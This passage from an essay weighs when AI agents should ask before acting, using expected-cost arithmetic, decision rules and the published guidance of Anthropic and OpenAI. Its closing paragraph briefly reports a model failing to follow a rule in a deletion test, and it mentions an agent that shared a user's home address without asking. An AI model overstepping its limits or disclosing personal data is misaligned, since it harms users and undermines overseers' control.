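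λ doesn't solve this either, since it treats one loss of 20 million minutes like 20 million losses of one minute. A fixed limit is more dependable. A user can decide that an agent must always ask before it does anything that could endanger someone or that nobody can undo. As the selective permission shows, this may cost only a few minutes a month.

Users also don't know how often their agent makes mistakes. Someone who wants to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,200 needs about 3,600 tasks in a row without a mistake, which takes three years at 100 tasks a month. By then, the company that provides the agent will have replaced the model several times. A company with millions of users could collect the same number of tasks in minutes, so it could publish the rate for each type of action.

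Without that figure, a user can work with a range. "Always allow" gains the user 176 minutes a month if the rate is one in 10,000 and loses 280 if it is one in 500. Two of the decision rules that Beckers and colleagues mention can be used without knowing how likely each rate is. One is to choose the option with the best worst case, and the other is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Both favour asking, because the possible loss of 280 minutes is larger than the possible gain of 176.

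Regulators who lack data sometimes use scores instead. SCSP, an American policy organisation, has published matching tables of harms and benefits. Users of its framework rate these from 1 to 5 and weight them by context. The tables make it harder to overlook a type of harm. But adding up such scores can't show that one loss is a thousand times worse than another, and with home addresses the difference could easily be that large.

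The same average can hide large differences between users. Suppose that 99 users in 100 would each lose 1,200 minutes to a mistake, while the last one, who is hiding from a violent former partner, would lose 121,200. The average is still 2,400. At one mistake in 2,000 tasks, "always allow" leaves each of the 99 users 140 minutes a month better off and the last one 5,860 minutes worse off. The average gain is still 80 minutes, so a company that looked only at the average would switch the setting on for everyone.

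Beckers and colleagues propose adding a penalty when a policy harms an identifiable group much more than the rest. The penalty can be large enough to rule out any such policy when a fairer one exists. But to apply it separately to each user, a company would need to know who is in hiding, which people in hiding should keep from it. Using a cautious setting for everyone's address avoids this problem, though people who don't need it lose a few minutes a month.

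Finally, some of the benefits go to the company. An agent that never stops to ask may complete more purchases, collect more data and look more impressive than its rivals. These benefits belong in the user's calculation only if they lead to a lower price or a better product. The company's own calculation may come out differently because it gains from each extra task, while the user bears most of the 2,400 minutes unless a court or regulator shifts that burden to the company. This is a reason to distrust a company's recommended setting, even if its engineers have estimated the mistake rate honestly.

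### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to weigh

Once a user has granted access, the model does much of the weighing of harm against benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents that describe how their models should do this.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies mainly on judgement. Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it would affect, whether they consented, how vulnerable they are, and how much difference Claude's own action makes. These are largely the terms of the calculation above, but without numbers or a fixed λ. The constitution also treats unhelpfulness as a real downside, so refusing is not automatically the safe choice.

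The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more emphasis on what the user has authorised. An agent should act within an agreed scope, which sets out which side effects it may cause, such as spending money, sharing data or changing files, and when it should stop and ask. Within that scope, it should avoid side effects the user wouldn't want and prefer reversible steps. For example, it might back up a file before editing it extensively.

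Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree on user autonomy. If a user wants to do something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards respecting their choice, and OpenAI's models may express concern but should also respect it. Either company's models would therefore usually grant "always allow" to a user who insists on it after a clear warning.

Neither the Model Spec nor the constitution governs Meta's Muse, but an agent following either would probably have asked before sending Matt Robb's address. It would have asked under the Model Spec because the scope of his permission was unclear, and under the constitution because a disclosure can't be undone and asking takes little effort.

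The difference matters more when the permission is clear. Suppose a user has said that any buyer may have their address, and then one buyer starts sending threats. Sharing the address is still within the agreed scope, so an agent that checked only the scope would send it, while one that weighed the likely harm would stop. OpenAI's model should also stop, but only because of the separate rule about side effects the user wouldn't want.

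Both documents also limit how much weight the model gives to the company's interests. The Model Spec tells models not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. The constitution lets Claude consider legal, financial or reputational damage that its own conduct could do to Anthropic, but otherwise gives Anthropic's interests no special weight in Claude's advice. These rules cover the model's behaviour, but they don't determine which permissions are on when the user first opens the app or how long the company keeps the data.

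A model can also weigh harm against benefit badly, or fail to follow the rule at all, as Claude Opus 5 did in Anthropic's deletion test. A user deciding whether to grant access should therefore count such failures in the mistake rate rather than assume the model's principles will prevent them.
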